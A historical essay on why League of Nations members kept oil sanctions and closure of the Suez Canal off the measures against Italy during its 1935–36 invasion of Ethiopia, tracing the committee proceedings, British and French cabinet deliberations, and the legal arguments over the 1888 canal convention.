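# Why oil sanctions and closure of the Suez Canal were withheld from Italy, 1935–36

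## The invasion of Ethiopia and the two measures left out

On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, an independent African empire that Europeans then usually called Abyssinia. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had founded to keep the peace. Within days most of the League's members agreed that Italy had broken its founding treaty, the Covenant, and by January 1936 some fifty governments had restricted their dealings with Italy. But League members kept selling oil to Italy, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to the Italian ships that carried men and supplies to the war, which Italy won in seven months.

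Italy already held two colonies on Ethiopia's borders, Eritrea on the Red Sea and Italian Somaliland on the Indian Ocean, and had tried to conquer the country once before, losing badly at Adowa in 1896. The quarrel of 1935 grew out of a clash on 5 December 1934 at Walwal, a group of wells in desert that both sides claimed. Ethiopia asked for arbitration. Italy demanded an apology and compensation, and began shipping troops. According to the American official account, *Italian Conquest of Ethiopia 1935-1936*, the American ambassador in Rome, Breckinridge Long, told Washington in February 1935 that arms factories around Milan were working day and night, that 30,000 men had reportedly left Naples, and that the plan seemed to call for 200,000 or 300,000. Italy used merchant ships instead of naval vessels to disguise the traffic, and moved some 300,000 soldiers to the two colonies over the spring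 and summer.

About 200,000 troops under Marshal Emilio De Bono crossed from Eritrea on the first day without a declaration of war, and a smaller force under General Rodolfo Graziani attacked from Somaliland. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* gives De Bono more than half a million men at the invasion, a number that fits better with the strength Italy built up during the war. The Ethiopians could raise at least 350,000 men, most of them armed with little more than rifles, and their air force had thirteen aircraft and four pilots. De Bono took Adowa within days but then advanced so slowly that Mussolini replaced him with Marshal Pietro Badoglio in November. An Ethiopian counter-attack in December halted the Italians for a time. Mussolini authorised mustard gas, which Italian aircraft dropped on soldiers and civilians, and between February and the end of March 1936 Badoglio defeated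 the main Ethiopian armies one after another. Emperor Haile Selassie left his capital, Addis Ababa, on 2 May, and the Italians entered it three days later.

### How the League came to impose sanctions

Under Article 12 of the Covenant, members promised to take any serious dispute to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the arbitrators' award, the court's judgment or the Council's report. Under Article 16, a member that broke this promise was deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others, and they were then obliged to impose sanctions on it.

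The Council, on which Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union had permanent seats alongside a changing group of other states, gave the question to a committee of six on 5 October and had its answer two days later. The committee could work this quickly in good part because Italy had publicised its own invasion. Its report, reprinted in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936), relied heavily on the Italian High Commissioner's proclamation that he had ordered his troops across the Mareb, the frontier river, and on Italian communiqués describing the bombing of Adowa and an advance of some 20 kilometres. The committee concluded that Italy had "resorted to war in disregard of its covenants under Article 12". All thirteen Council members outside the dispute agreed, as did Ethiopia. The Italian delegate, Baron Pompeo Aloisi,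 protested that he had received the text only that morning and asked for a day's delay, which the Council refused.

The matter then went to the Assembly, where every member had a seat. Instead of calling a vote, its president announced that he would take silence as agreement and invited dissenters to speak. On 10 October he recorded two, Austria and Hungary. Albania, which had a treaty of alliance with Italy, said the next day that it could not join in sanctions. Aloisi asked in his speech why nobody had talked of sanctions when Japan attacked China or when Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco. The Bolivian delegate, whose government had asked without success for Article 16 to be applied in its own war, partly agreed with him about the past but concluded that the League should start applying the Covenant now.

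No organ of the League could order a country to stop trading with another. The Assembly therefore recommended that the members other than Italy and Ethiopia set up a conference with one delegate each, which became the Co-ordination Committee. At its first meeting, on 11 October, the Polish delegate pointed out that the committee was not an organ of the Council or the Assembly. It adopted "proposals", which each government then had to put into force through its own laws and customs service.

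The full committee, with fifty-odd delegations, was too large for drafting, so on the same day it created a smaller committee, which began with sixteen members and could add more. Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, wanted to call it the Committee of Initiative. Argentina and Switzerland did not want to be seen taking any initiative, so the delegates settled on the "Little Committee". It soon became known as the Committee of Eighteen. Augusto de Vasconcellos of Portugal chaired both committees, and the full committee decided to meet in private as a rule. On 19 October the full committee told the Committee of Eighteen to stay in session, watch over the sanctions and, if it chose, put new proposals directly to governments. The question of oil went to the Committee of Eighteen under that mandate.

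### The sanctions in force from 18 November 1935

The Co-ordination Committee adopted four proposals that restricted dealings with Italy. Governments could apply the first two as soon as they had the legal powers. The trade measures, Proposals III and IV, had a common starting date of 18 November 1935, from which historians usually count the sanctions. The last column of the table gives the number of governments that had reported each measure in force by the end of January 1936. These figures come from a count by League experts, printed in the same Canadian collection.

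| Proposal | Adopted | What governments undertook | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11 October | Stop arms exports to Italy; lift any ban on arms for Ethiopia | 50 |
| II | 14 October | Stop loans and credits to the Italian government and to public bodies, companies and individuals in Italy | 48 |
| III | 19 October | Stop imports from Italy and its colonies, except gold and silver | 44 |
| IV | 19 October | Stop exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium and its ores, iron ore, scrap iron, and metals used in alloys, such as nickel, chromium and tungsten | 47 |

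A fifth proposal asked members to help one another with the losses, for instance by buying from each other what they had bought from Italy. The text of Proposal I clearly lifted restrictions on arms sales to Ethiopia, although Ristuccia describes it as an arms ban on both belligerents.

Proposal I kept finished weapons from Italy, while Proposals II and III were meant to reduce its ability to pay for imports. If Italians could neither sell abroad nor borrow, their government would have to buy imports with its reserves of gold and foreign currency, which would eventually run down. Proposal IV was the only one that withheld raw materials. Its list included mules and camels but not petrol, even though Italy was fighting with lorries and aircraft.

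The committee left oil off the list because it included a product only if League members were its main exporters. Robert Coulondre, the French delegate on the economic questions, explained on 2 November that members did not entirely control oil, copper, iron or steel, and that an embargo on them "would therefore be ineffective". The most important non-member was the United States, which had never joined the League and was one of the world's two largest oil exporters. Germany and Japan had given notice of withdrawal in 1933.

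The rule had some strange results when applied product by product. The Spanish delegate, José Cantos, complained that his country had to stop selling iron ore to Italy while anyone could still sell Italy the finished steel. He thought only Italian foundry workers would suffer. Coulondre conceded the logic but defended the measure because Italy would pay much more for steel than for the ore to make it. That was a fair answer if the aim was to drain Italy's reserves slowly, but not much help if the aim was to stop an army already in the field. The Ethiopian delegate, Tecle Hawariate, had warned the Assembly on 10 October that any delay could destroy the effect of sanctions altogether.

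### Why oil and the canal looked decisive

Italy had hardly any oil of its own. Its wells produced about 16,000 tons of crude in 1935, according to figures Ristuccia collected. The League's oil experts, who reported in February 1936, put Italian consumption of petroleum products in 1935 at about 3.5 million tons, so home production covered less than half of one per cent. Imports had risen from nearly 3 million tons in 1934 to an estimated 3.8 million in 1935, and the experts thought that about 300,000 tons of the increase had gone into storage. Even so, they estimated year-end stocks at 700,000 to 800,000 tons, less than three months' use.

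The campaign depended on engines more than any earlier colonial war had. Frank Walters, a former League official who wrote its history in 1952, argued that the Italians were fighting with planes, tanks and lorries against men on foot, and that without oil they would have had "no choice but to retreat". Ristuccia quotes Walters and also cites the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, according to which Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week".

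The remark is second-hand, and it cannot be literally true if Italy had more than two months' oil in store. The experts' figures also raise a difficulty for Walters. The experts estimated that the theatre of war used 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month in the last five months of 1935, a tenth or less of what Italy as a whole was using. If oil had run short, the government could have supplied the army first and let factories and motorists go without, though it would still have needed fuel for the ships carrying the army's supplies. Ristuccia goes further and takes it as generally acknowledged that when sanctions began Italy already had enough men and stores to win, whatever the League did short of military action. An embargo in November 1935 might well have done great damage to the Italian economy, but it is much less certain that it would have done so before the Ethiopian armies collapsed in the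 spring.

The canal mattered because Italy had no usable land route to its East African colonies, so nearly every soldier, shell and lorry from Italy had to go by sea. Ships sailed from Naples across the eastern Mediterranean, through Suez and down the Red Sea to Massawa, Eritrea's main port. The only alternative was to leave the Mediterranean at Gibraltar and sail round Africa, a voyage several times as long. Closing the canal would therefore have strained the army's supply of everything it needed, including oil, however much Italy could buy elsewhere. With troops in Egypt and a fleet in the eastern Mediterranean, Britain had the means to close it, although the Constantinople Convention of 1888 declared the canal open to ships of every flag in war as in peace. By October a large army was already beyond the canal with months of stores, but it would still have needed replacements, ammunition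 and fuel for as long as the war lasted.

### Economic and military sanctions

The governments concerned cared a great deal about the difference between economic and military sanctions. An oil embargo was an economic sanction, meaning a ban on trade or finance that each state applies within its own jurisdiction. Romanian customs officers could refuse to clear a tanker for Genoa, or a London bank could turn down a loan, without anyone having to touch an Italian ship. A military sanction, such as a blockade, is carried out by a state using force or the threat of it. The British and French governments considered closure of the canal a military sanction because an Italian captain who arrived at Port Said and refused to turn back would have to be stopped by armed force.

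Giuseppe Motta, the Swiss delegate, distinguished economic from military sanctions in the Assembly on 10 October. He noted that only one of the parties had so far mentioned sanctions involving force, and said that Switzerland did not regard economic and financial sanctions as hostile acts. It would join in economic measures as far as its neutrality allowed, but would take no part in military ones. Many other members had agreed to act on the same understanding, though they said so less plainly. But Italy had not accepted this distinction, which the states imposing sanctions had drawn themselves, and nothing obliged Mussolini to limit his response to economic measures.

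### People and dates

Stanley Baldwin was the British prime minister throughout the war. His foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, resigned in December 1935 over a plan to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia. Anthony Eden, until then the minister for League affairs, succeeded him. Sir Robert Vansittart was the senior official at the Foreign Office, and Admiral Sir Ernle Chatfield, the First Sea Lord, was the professional head of the Royal Navy. Laval was both prime minister and foreign minister of France until January 1936, when Pierre-Étienne Flandin became foreign minister. Benito Mussolini had ruled Italy since 1922, by this time as dictator.

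President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Mussolini in August 1935 that a war would be a calamity for the whole world. On 5 October he banned arms exports to both sides, as American neutrality law required. Four days later his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, told the American representatives in Geneva that the United States wished to act independently of the League.

The main events in order:

- **3 October 1935:** Italy invades Ethiopia.
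- **7 October 1935:** The members of the League Council, Italy apart, find that Italy has gone to war in breach of the Covenant.
- **11–19 October 1935:** The Co-ordination Committee adopts Proposals I to V.
- **6 November 1935:** The Committee of Eighteen adopts Proposal IVA, which would add oil, coal, iron and steel to the banned exports at a date still to be fixed.
- **18 November 1935:** The trade sanctions take effect.
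- **10 December 1935:** Britain and France submit the Hoare–Laval plan to Italy and Ethiopia.
- **22 January 1936:** The Committee of Eighteen sets up a committee of experts on an oil embargo, which reports on 12 February.
- **2 March 1936:** Eden proposes oil sanctions at Geneva.
- **7 March 1936:** German troops enter the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep demilitarised.
- **5 May 1936:** Italian troops enter Addis Ababa.
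- **4 July 1936:** The League decides to end sanctions.

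## How the oil embargo was put off, October 1935 to March 1936

The League's Committee of Eighteen approved an oil embargo in principle on 6 November 1935 but set no date for governments to impose it. The committee never withdrew its approval, and no League body ever voted against an embargo, but over the next four months one government or another always had a reason to wait. By the time Britain supported the embargo, in March 1936, the Italians had nearly won the war.

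The British Cabinet considered oil on 9 October, six days after the invasion. An official committee on wartime trade had advised ministers to be ready to help cut off essential materials from Italy, above all coal and oil. Ristuccia writes that the Cabinet approved oil sanctions in principle that day. In *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, Smith (1977) used the Cabinet papers opened to historians in 1967 and found a narrower decision. Ministers agreed to refuse Italian imports, to stop loans, credits and arms and, if other countries would do the same, to stop selling or chartering ships to Italy. They liked the ban on imports best because it put pressure on Italy without raising the question of belligerent rights, the claims that a state at war makes over other countries' shipping. They also worried that a coal embargo would put British miners out of work and that the government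 would have to answer to voters for it.

A week earlier, on 2 October, the same ministers had been willing to support the fullest economic sanctions that League members could agree on. The idea of an approval in principle may come from that broad formula. By 9 October they feared that Eden might get such an agreement at Geneva, and Hoare wrote telling him not to let the discussions start from a British proposal. Eden took the letter as a reason to hurry. Three of the five proposals that the Co-ordination Committee adopted by 19 October were his, but none of the five covered oil.

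### Riddell's proposal and Coulondre's condition

Walter Riddell, who represented Canada at Geneva, made the first formal move on oil. In October he had complained in a sub-committee, without success, that it was unfair to ban exports of a raw material while other countries freely sold the products made from it. The Spanish protest about iron ore gave him a second chance on 2 November, when he proposed adding petroleum, coal, iron and steel in principle to the list in Proposal IV. The Committee of Eighteen would name a starting date once enough governments had accepted the principle for the embargo to work.

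Riddell's draft therefore contained a condition from the start, but a fairly mild one that wide enough acceptance among League members might have satisfied. The condition hardened over the next three days, as the minutes published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs show. At the sub-committee on economic measures on 4 November, Coulondre reminded the delegates that countries outside the League, "one in particular", controlled much of the world's oil. He plainly meant the United States. He said he understood the proposal as a decision of principle that would not come into force until the non-members whose help was needed had joined in.

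A drafting group of Canada, Poland, Spain and the Soviet Union then wrote a text under which the embargo would start when circumstances allowed League members to make it effective. On 5 November Coulondre had the sub-committee replace this with "as soon as the conditions necessary to render this extension effective have been realised". The new wording did not mention League members, which fitted his view that the decision lay with countries outside the League.

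Most of the other delegates also wanted the condition, which suggests that it was not simply a French manoeuvre to bury the embargo. The Soviet delegate said openly that the measure could not work without the non-members. Romania would apply it once Coulondre's condition was met, and the Dutch and British delegates accepted his interpretation. The Soviet Union and Romania both exported oil and had an interest in not losing their Italian customers to American companies. Coulondre himself suggested adding copper to the list, but dropped the idea when few supported it. He also resisted a British amendment that would have left the list open-ended, because it would have gone no further than Proposal IV and might have deterred the non-members, who would not know what they were being asked to join.

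Two delegates raised concerns about the proposal. Suetens of Belgium asked what negotiations the committee meant to open with the non-members, and whether anyone expected them to succeed soon. If they dragged on, he said, Italy would know that an embargo was coming but not when. It still had a fair stock of foreign currency and would buy at once wherever it could, so the embargo would have no effect by the time it began. García Oldini of Chile wanted to find out what the non-members would do before deciding. If League members announced a ban on goods they did not control, he thought, outsiders would naturally sell Italy more and keep the new customers. The chairman noted that only Chile opposed the proposal.

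Coulondre gave Suetens a weak answer. He suggested that the committee send its decision to the non-members and leave each League government to approach them as it saw fit, since the matter called for discretion. The embargo now depended on American co-operation, and no one was responsible for obtaining it.

Events partly confirmed what Suetens had said. Italy did build up its oil stocks during 1935, although some of that oil must have arrived before he spoke. The Italian index of wholesale oil prices rose from 85 in June 1935 to 108 in October and 120 in November, which Ristuccia attributes to the expectation of an embargo. That expectation probably explains part of the rise, but the Italian government also raised taxes on oil products twice in the second half of October.

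The Committee of Eighteen adopted the text on 6 November as Proposal IVA. Governments were to reply, and if their replies and other available information justified it, the committee would propose a date for the embargo to begin. Stucki of Switzerland described the text as "a contingent statement" that did not yet oblige anyone to act. Komarnicki of Poland took it to mean that, if the replies conflicted, the committee would reconsider how to apply the embargo but not whether to have one. The delegates still drafted the list carefully, as if they expected customs officers to use it. Spain wanted to include toluol, a coal product used in explosives, and Yugoslavia secured an exception for some 1,600 wagons of lignite a year that people near the Italian frontier burned to heat their homes. On 8 November Italian troops took Makale, the next large town on the road south from Adowa.

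### Laval's postponement and the decisions of 2 December

Vasconcellos called the Committee of Eighteen for 28 November to consider the additions to the list, but it did not meet that day. Laval had asked for a delay because his government was in danger in the French parliament, and British Official Wireless, in *Oil Sanctions* (1935), announced on 25 November that the committee would meet at some later date. According to Hansard (1935), the official record of Parliament, the Labour member Josiah Wedgwood asked in the Commons on 5 December why the meeting had been put off, and whether anyone had sought the views of Russia, the Netherlands and Turkey as well as those of France. In a debate the following February, also in Hansard, another member argued that this delay had first given American correspondents the impression that Britain was wavering.

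The postponement gave Italy time to buy oil, as Suetens had foreseen, but Italy gained little territory from it. The northern army had hardly moved since capturing Makale, and Badoglio did not take command until 26 November.

On 2 December Canada disowned its delegate, Riddell. He had acted without instructions, only days after a new government under Mackenzie King took office, and newspapers had begun to call his idea the Canadian proposal. Ernest Lapointe, who was in charge of external affairs while King was away, told the press that Riddell had given his own opinion, not the government's, and that Canada had no intention of taking the lead on oil. Lapointe came from Quebec, where many people sympathised with Italy or feared another European war. Proposal IVA still stood, since the Committee of Eighteen had adopted it and other governments had accepted it, but no other government replaced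 Canada as the embargo's sponsor.

The British Cabinet met on the same day and agreed to support an oil embargo in principle. Hoare was to press ahead with peace talks first, however, and if they were going well when the Committee of Eighteen met, he could ask for the date to be put off again. Ministers were also unsure what France would do if Italy attacked British forces. In the Commons that week Hoare spoke only of the support for an embargo. He said that the League had already accepted it in principle and that Britain would take its share in whatever collective action followed.

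The committee was now due to meet on 12 December. That morning the Evening Post's *Oil Sanctions* (1935) still gave the extension of the embargo as its immediate business. By then Hoare had been to Paris, and the Hoare–Laval plan had gone to Italy and Ethiopia. Laval and Eden spoke to the committee about the plan instead of oil. The next day the chairman put off the committee's further business until the plan had been examined, according to Baldwin's statement to the Commons in Hansard (1935). It is hard to blame Laval alone for this postponement, because the British Cabinet had decided ten days earlier to put peace talks before oil. TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* goes further and treats the plan as an attempt by both foreign ministries to make an oil sanction unnecessary.

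Public anger in Britain destroyed the plan within days and forced Hoare out, but it did not revive the proposal for an oil embargo. On 24 December Eden, the new foreign secretary, briefed the Dominions' representatives in London. John Dulanty, the Irish High Commissioner, described the briefing to the head of his foreign ministry the same day in *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (Dulanty, 1935). Eden said he had found nobody at Geneva keen to act on oil for the moment. The American position was unclear, and the dictator of Venezuela, another large producer, had just died, leaving his successor's policy unknown. South Africa and New Zealand wanted the embargo. Eden said that he had not dropped it, but that it was "hardly expedient" at present. He also thought the experts might well report in January that supplies from outside the League would make it ineffective.

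This pause came at the worst point of the war for Italy. In the second half of December the Ethiopians drove the Italians back from the Takkaze river and out of much of the territory De Bono had taken, and one of their commanders, Ras Imru, reached the Eritrean frontier in several places. The fighting probably led the British to think that delay would do little harm. Eden later told Dulanty and the other High Commissioners that until well into the winter the British had not believed Italy could win. They also thought Italy was running out of money. The head of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company had told Eden that Italian oil supplies were falling short for lack of cash. In a conversation early in 1936, printed in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, Eden put the Italian gold reserve at half its recent level and thought the loss might restrain Mussolini more than an oil embargo would. A government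 that expected a long war could wait for the existing sanctions to take effect. That was a reasonable view at Christmas, but it left Ethiopia badly exposed if the military forecast was wrong.

### Sending the question to experts

The British Cabinet discussed oil again on 15 January 1936. According to *Embargo on Oil* (1936), a press report based on the account in *The Times*, the government still accepted the proposed embargo, provided that all League members acted together and that it could be expected to work, and held that the League should make the necessary inquiries. On 22 January the League's Committee of Eighteen appointed a committee of experts to study the oil trade and oil shipping and report on whether an embargo would be effective.

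In its resolution at this meeting, the committee recalled Proposal IVA, repeated its condition and asked the experts for an early report, but only on petroleum. The other half of the proposal, on coal, iron and steel, was dropped without being formally withdrawn. The resolution does not support Ristuccia's claim that the League finally abandoned Proposal IVA at this meeting because it would probably not have worked.

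There was a good case for an inquiry, since the embargo depended on whether it would work and nobody had yet measured Italy's stocks or the tankers available to it. But the committee could have ordered one in November, when it made effectiveness the condition. Some of those involved also doubted that the findings would matter. The Ashburton Guardian's *Oil Sanctions* (1936) reports that in early February Eden assured the Commons that no time would be lost in preparing the report. In the same week a member of the British delegation talked privately to Prentiss Gilbert, the American consul at Geneva. Gilbert cabled his impression to Washington in *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, writing that the whole tone of the conversation was that no oil embargo would actually be applied. The British official said the committee might set a fairly distant date and then, when the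 day came, lift the embargo on the ground that it could not be effective. He did not expect the committee to meet before March.

The official was right about the timing, but his guess was not government policy, and the Cabinet soon decided otherwise. The experts reported on 12 February that an embargo by League members alone would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy, and that it would work only if the United States also held its exports to the normal level. Governments then took more than two weeks to consider the findings. The Otago Daily Times reported in *Oil Sanctions* (1936) that the British delegate would probably go to Geneva without rigid instructions, so that he could consult the other League members before committing himself.

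The war turned in Italy's favour in the six weeks from 22 January to 2 March. Between 20 and 24 January, as the committee met, the Italians stopped the Ethiopian counter-offensive in the Tembien, the hill country west of Makale. In February Badoglio attacked the Ethiopian army that held Amba Aradam, a mountain south of the town. TWL Ethiopia reports that the Italians used 170 aircraft and 280 guns, and that they dropped forty tons of bombs in one five-hour period, along with large quantities of mustard gas. Many died, including the Ethiopian commander, Ras Mulugeta.

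### The British Cabinet of 26 February

Eden now began to press the Cabinet for an oil embargo. On 19 February he told his colleagues that, according to information from Italy, Mussolini's government was unlikely to react violently to an embargo and Italian morale would suffer. Two days later Haile Selassie appealed to Britain for help and suggested that it take over Ethiopia under a mandate, just as it already ran several territories for the League. According to Smith, Eden conceded in a memorandum circulated on 22 February that the experts' report was discouraging and that there was little prospect of American help. He still wanted an embargo, including a ban on carrying oil to Italy in British tankers, provided other League members joined in. If it failed, he wanted the League to go further, for instance by stopping all its members' shipping to Italy.

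Eden gave no hint of this in public. On 24 February he told the Commons that the sanctions already in force would have an important effect in time and that oil was "a sanction like any other". Wedgwood saw treachery in the speech. TWL Ethiopia cites the speech as proof that Eden's policy hardly differed from Hoare's, which is a fair conclusion from the speech alone.

The Cabinet discussed his memorandum on 26 February and was badly divided. According to Smith, ministers by then had little fear of a "mad dog" act against the fleet, and opponents of an embargo relied mainly on the experts' report. They argued that an embargo would not work and would damage British business in Italy for nothing, when Britain was already losing more trade through sanctions than any other League member. They also said it might push Mussolini towards Hitler. Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister responsible for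 the navy, added that the fleet was overstretched and should not have to do more for an ineffective measure.

Ministers who favoured an embargo argued that even one that let some oil through would make Italy spend more of its shrinking gold reserves. They doubted that Hitler wanted Mussolini as an ally. They also pointed to opinion in the United States, the Dominions and the British trade unions, and warned that the government would be blamed if Ethiopia collapsed without further help. This last point mattered most to Baldwin. He said that refusing an embargo would be disastrous for his own position and the government's, because voters had shown in the November election that they wanted to try the League system. He would never agree to a blockade, but he believed Europe had a right to know whether collective economic sanctions worked, so that each country could decide how far to rely on them.

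Baldwin's argument prevailed, and the Cabinet decided that Eden should support an oil embargo at the earliest date the other committee members would accept, but should not take the lead. Eyres Monsell and Walter Runciman, the trade minister, had their dissent recorded in the minutes.

Eden explained the decision to the High Commissioners on Saturday. According to a second *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (Dulanty, 1936), he told them that Wednesday's discussion had removed his doubts. He mentioned Britain's loss of standing in America over the Hoare–Laval plan, and the recent Italian victories, which had made the government reconsider whether Italy could win. His claim to have gone into the meeting undecided is hard to reconcile with a memorandum in favour of the embargo written four days before. He may have wanted the decision to look like the work of the whole Cabinet.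 A Foreign Office official told the meeting that Mexico and the Soviet Union strongly supported an embargo and that Romania would probably fall into line, but nobody knew what France would do.

### Geneva, 2 March 1936

While Eden was talking to the High Commissioners, the second battle in the Tembien was ending. Between 27 and 29 February the Italians defeated the Ethiopian armies in the centre of the northern front, and the survivors fell back to join the Emperor. Imru's army in the west, though still unbeaten, had to retreat across the Takkaze under bombs and gas. When the Committee of Eighteen met on 2 March, the Emperor's army was the only large force between Badoglio and Addis Ababa.

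Flandin, for France, asked for one more attempt at peace before the Committee of Eighteen continued its work on oil sanctions. He wanted the Committee of Thirteen, which consisted of all the members of the League Council except Italy and Ethiopia, to consider another urgent appeal to the two sides. He relied on that committee's promise, made at its last meeting, not to miss any chance of a settlement. As Smith points out, he left out its finding that there was no reason to expect one.

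Eden agreed to the delay, then said that his government favoured an oil embargo and would join an early one if the other League members that were the main suppliers and carriers of oil did the same. His instructions did not allow him to propose an embargo, though historians often call this statement a British proposal. Under Coulondre's reading of Proposal IVA, the embargo had to wait for the United States, but Eden's condition covered only League members, which meant that Britain had stopped treating American co-operation as essential. Judging by what his officials had told the High Commissioners on Saturday, several of the League suppliers were ready to take part.

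Ristuccia writes that fierce opposition inside the British and French cabinets blocked the March proposal, but the minutes that Smith used do not support this for the British cabinet. Two British ministers strongly opposed the embargo and were overruled. In Smith's account, the French were adamantly against it and could stop the committee from considering it seriously because Britain would not act without them. The British opponents did secure an order that Eden not take the lead, so he could not propose a date to the committee and force France to refuse openly. Baldwin's colleagues had accepted that limit knowing that the French position was uncertain. The limit allowed France to stall the embargo in March merely by requesting an appeal.

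On 5 March Eden explained the reason for that request to the Cabinet. Mussolini had warned Flandin that Italy would respond to an oil embargo by leaving the League and renouncing the Locarno agreements. In these treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy had guaranteed Germany's frontiers with France and Belgium and the demilitarisation of the Rhineland. Flandin wanted to know whether Britain would still help France if Italy withdrew and Germany then sent troops into the Rhineland. The ministers were impatient with the question. They knew that Hitler wanted to restore German military control there but did not expect him to act on his own. They decided that if Italy renounced the agreements, the remaining signatories could discuss what to do. German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March.

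French ministers therefore had a real danger in mind when they asked for delay, and they judged its timing better than the British did. This does not show that waiting made France safer, since Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland on 7 March even though the League had imposed no oil embargo and Italy had not left Locarno. The League powers then turned to Germany, and by the time they returned to Ethiopia at the end of the month, the Italian conquest could no longer be reversed.

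By then an embargo would have come too late in any case. The experts had calculated that even one applied by every country would need three to three and a half months to take full effect. If the committee had started an embargo on 28 November, it would have taken full effect in the first half of March, while the Emperor's army was still in the field. One started on 2 March would not have done so until June, a month after the Italians entered Addis Ababa.

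According to Smith, the Committee of Eighteen never met again after it adjourned on 4 March. It had sent the oil experts back to work out which products an embargo should cover. Members of Parliament kept asking about oil. On 6 April Eden referred them to an earlier government answer, printed in Hansard (1936), that the Committee of Eighteen would be guided largely by the results of the Committee of Thirteen's peace efforts. Badoglio had already defeated the Emperor's army at Maychew on 31 March. When the League ended sanctions in July, Proposal IVA still had no starting date.

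## Why the canal stayed open

The Committee of Eighteen argued over oil for four months, but it never drafted a proposal to close the Suez Canal. Britain and France had agreed in September 1935, about three weeks before the invasion, not to seek sanctions of that kind. Eden defended the decision in Parliament the following May, saying that closure would have led to war with Italy and that a treaty of 1888 barred it unless the League acted.

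### What the 1888 convention allowed

Nine powers, including Britain, France and Italy, signed the *Convention respecting the Free Navigation of the Suez Maritime Canal* at Constantinople on 29 October 1888. They agreed in Article I that the canal would always be open to merchant ships and warships of every flag, in war as in peace, and that nobody would blockade it. Article IV applied this even to the warships of states at war. It also banned acts of war in the canal and its ports, even if the Ottoman Empire, then sovereign over Egypt, was itself at war.

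Under Article V, states at war could not land or load troops and munitions in the canal or its ports, except in detachments of up to 1,000 men when an accident held up traffic. Their warships had to pass through quickly and could stay no more than 24 hours at Port Said or Suez. These rules did not hinder the Italian transports of 1935, which picked up soldiers in Italy and landed them in East Africa.

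Britain could have used the convention's clauses on the defence of Egypt to justify putting soldiers along the canal's banks, but not to justify turning back an Italian ship. Articles IX and X let the Egyptian government and the Ottoman Sultan take measures to protect the canal, defend Egypt and keep order, free of the restrictions in Articles IV, V, VII and VIII. Britain had taken over the Sultan's role under the convention after the First World War. It could also cite a threat to Egypt, since Italy was moving troops in Libya, its colony on Egypt's western border. But the exemption did not extend to the promise of free passage in Article I, and under Article XI measures taken for Egypt's defence "shall not interfere with the free use of the Canal".

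### The case that the Covenant came first

Supporters of closure relied on Article 20 of the Covenant, in which League members agreed that the Covenant cancelled any obligations among themselves that were inconsistent with it. Article 16 required them to cut off all trade and financial relations with a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant, and to prevent dealings between its citizens and those of any other state. If letting the Italian army through the canal conflicted with that duty, Italy could no longer rely on the 1888 convention's promise of free passage. Many international lawyers held that Article 20 could override the convention, according to the Manawatu Times' *Can Suez Canal Be Closed?* (1935), which repeated a late-September story from a London newspaper.

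Hansard records attempts in Parliament to get the British government to take a position on the canal before the war. In May 1935 Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal member, asked whether the government had told Italy what Britain's obligations would mean for Italian use of the canal. Sir John Simon, then foreign secretary, replied that it had not, and that he had no reason to think the Italians were unaware of those obligations. On 5 June Mander asked whether the government had drawn Italy's attention to the effect of Article 20 on the 1888 treaty. Eden answered "No, Sir", and gave the same reply when Mander asked for an assurance that the government was not overlooking the point. Two days later another speaker wanted Britain to tell Italy frankly that it would lose the use of the canal if it used force. He thought that the longer Britain waited, the harder it would be for Mussolini to give way without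 losing prestige.

The argument from Article 20 was a good one against Italy, which had accepted the article with the rest of the Covenant when it joined the League. The 1888 treaty also dated from a time when states could lawfully go to war and outsiders normally treated both sides alike. League members had since promised to treat a state that broke the Covenant differently from its victim.

But Article 20 did not cover everyone to whom Britain and France had made the promise. Germany had also signed the convention, and its membership of the League lapsed in October 1935. It would have suffered little if Britain stopped only Italian ships, but it could have complained that Britain was breaking a treaty with a non-member. *Suez Canal Neutrality* reported a different objection from the Marquis de Vogüé, chairman of the Suez Canal Company, who told the company's annual meeting in June 1936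 that the Treaty of Versailles had expressly confirmed the convention. The Covenant was the first part of that same treaty, and its drafters are unlikely to have meant both to confirm the canal's status and to abolish it. But they could have meant free passage to continue except when a League member went to war illegally.

The wording of Article 16 was a bigger problem for the case for closure. Its first paragraph covered trade, finance and personal dealings. An Italian ship carrying Italian soldiers from Naples to an Italian colony traded with no one on the way, except to pay canal dues and perhaps buy coal or water. Members might have had to stop those transactions, but the paragraph did not plainly oblige them to stop the ship. The second paragraph covered the use of force and required the Council to recommend what forces members should contribute. The League therefore had a reasonable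 legal basis for authorising closure, but it is much harder to argue that Article 16 obliged Britain to close the canal without such a recommendation.

### What had happened in earlier wars

Before 1914 states at war had used the canal freely. Spain sent a squadron through in 1898 to fight the Americans in the Philippines, although it recalled the ships before they got there. In 1904 part of Russia's Baltic fleet went through on its way to fight Japan, which is a better test because Japan was Britain's ally and Britain had a reason to stop the ships. Britain had troops in Egypt and could have obstructed them, although *The Suez Canal*, a newspaper article of November 1935, took the passage as evidence that Britain had been powerless to interfere. Britain had also agreed with France earlier in 1904 to put the convention into effect, and it kept to the convention somewhat to its ally's disadvantage.

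Britain behaved differently in the First World War, when in practice no enemy could use the canal. It went to war with the Ottoman Empire in November 1914, declared a protectorate over Egypt the next month and fought off an Ottoman attack on the canal in February 1915. Allied and neutral ships continued to use the canal, subject to British checks. The authorities forced German and Austrian merchant ships sheltering in the canal ports out to sea, where British warships captured them. The British argued that they were defending the canal and that the convention gave ships a right to pass through, not to stay in port indefinitely.

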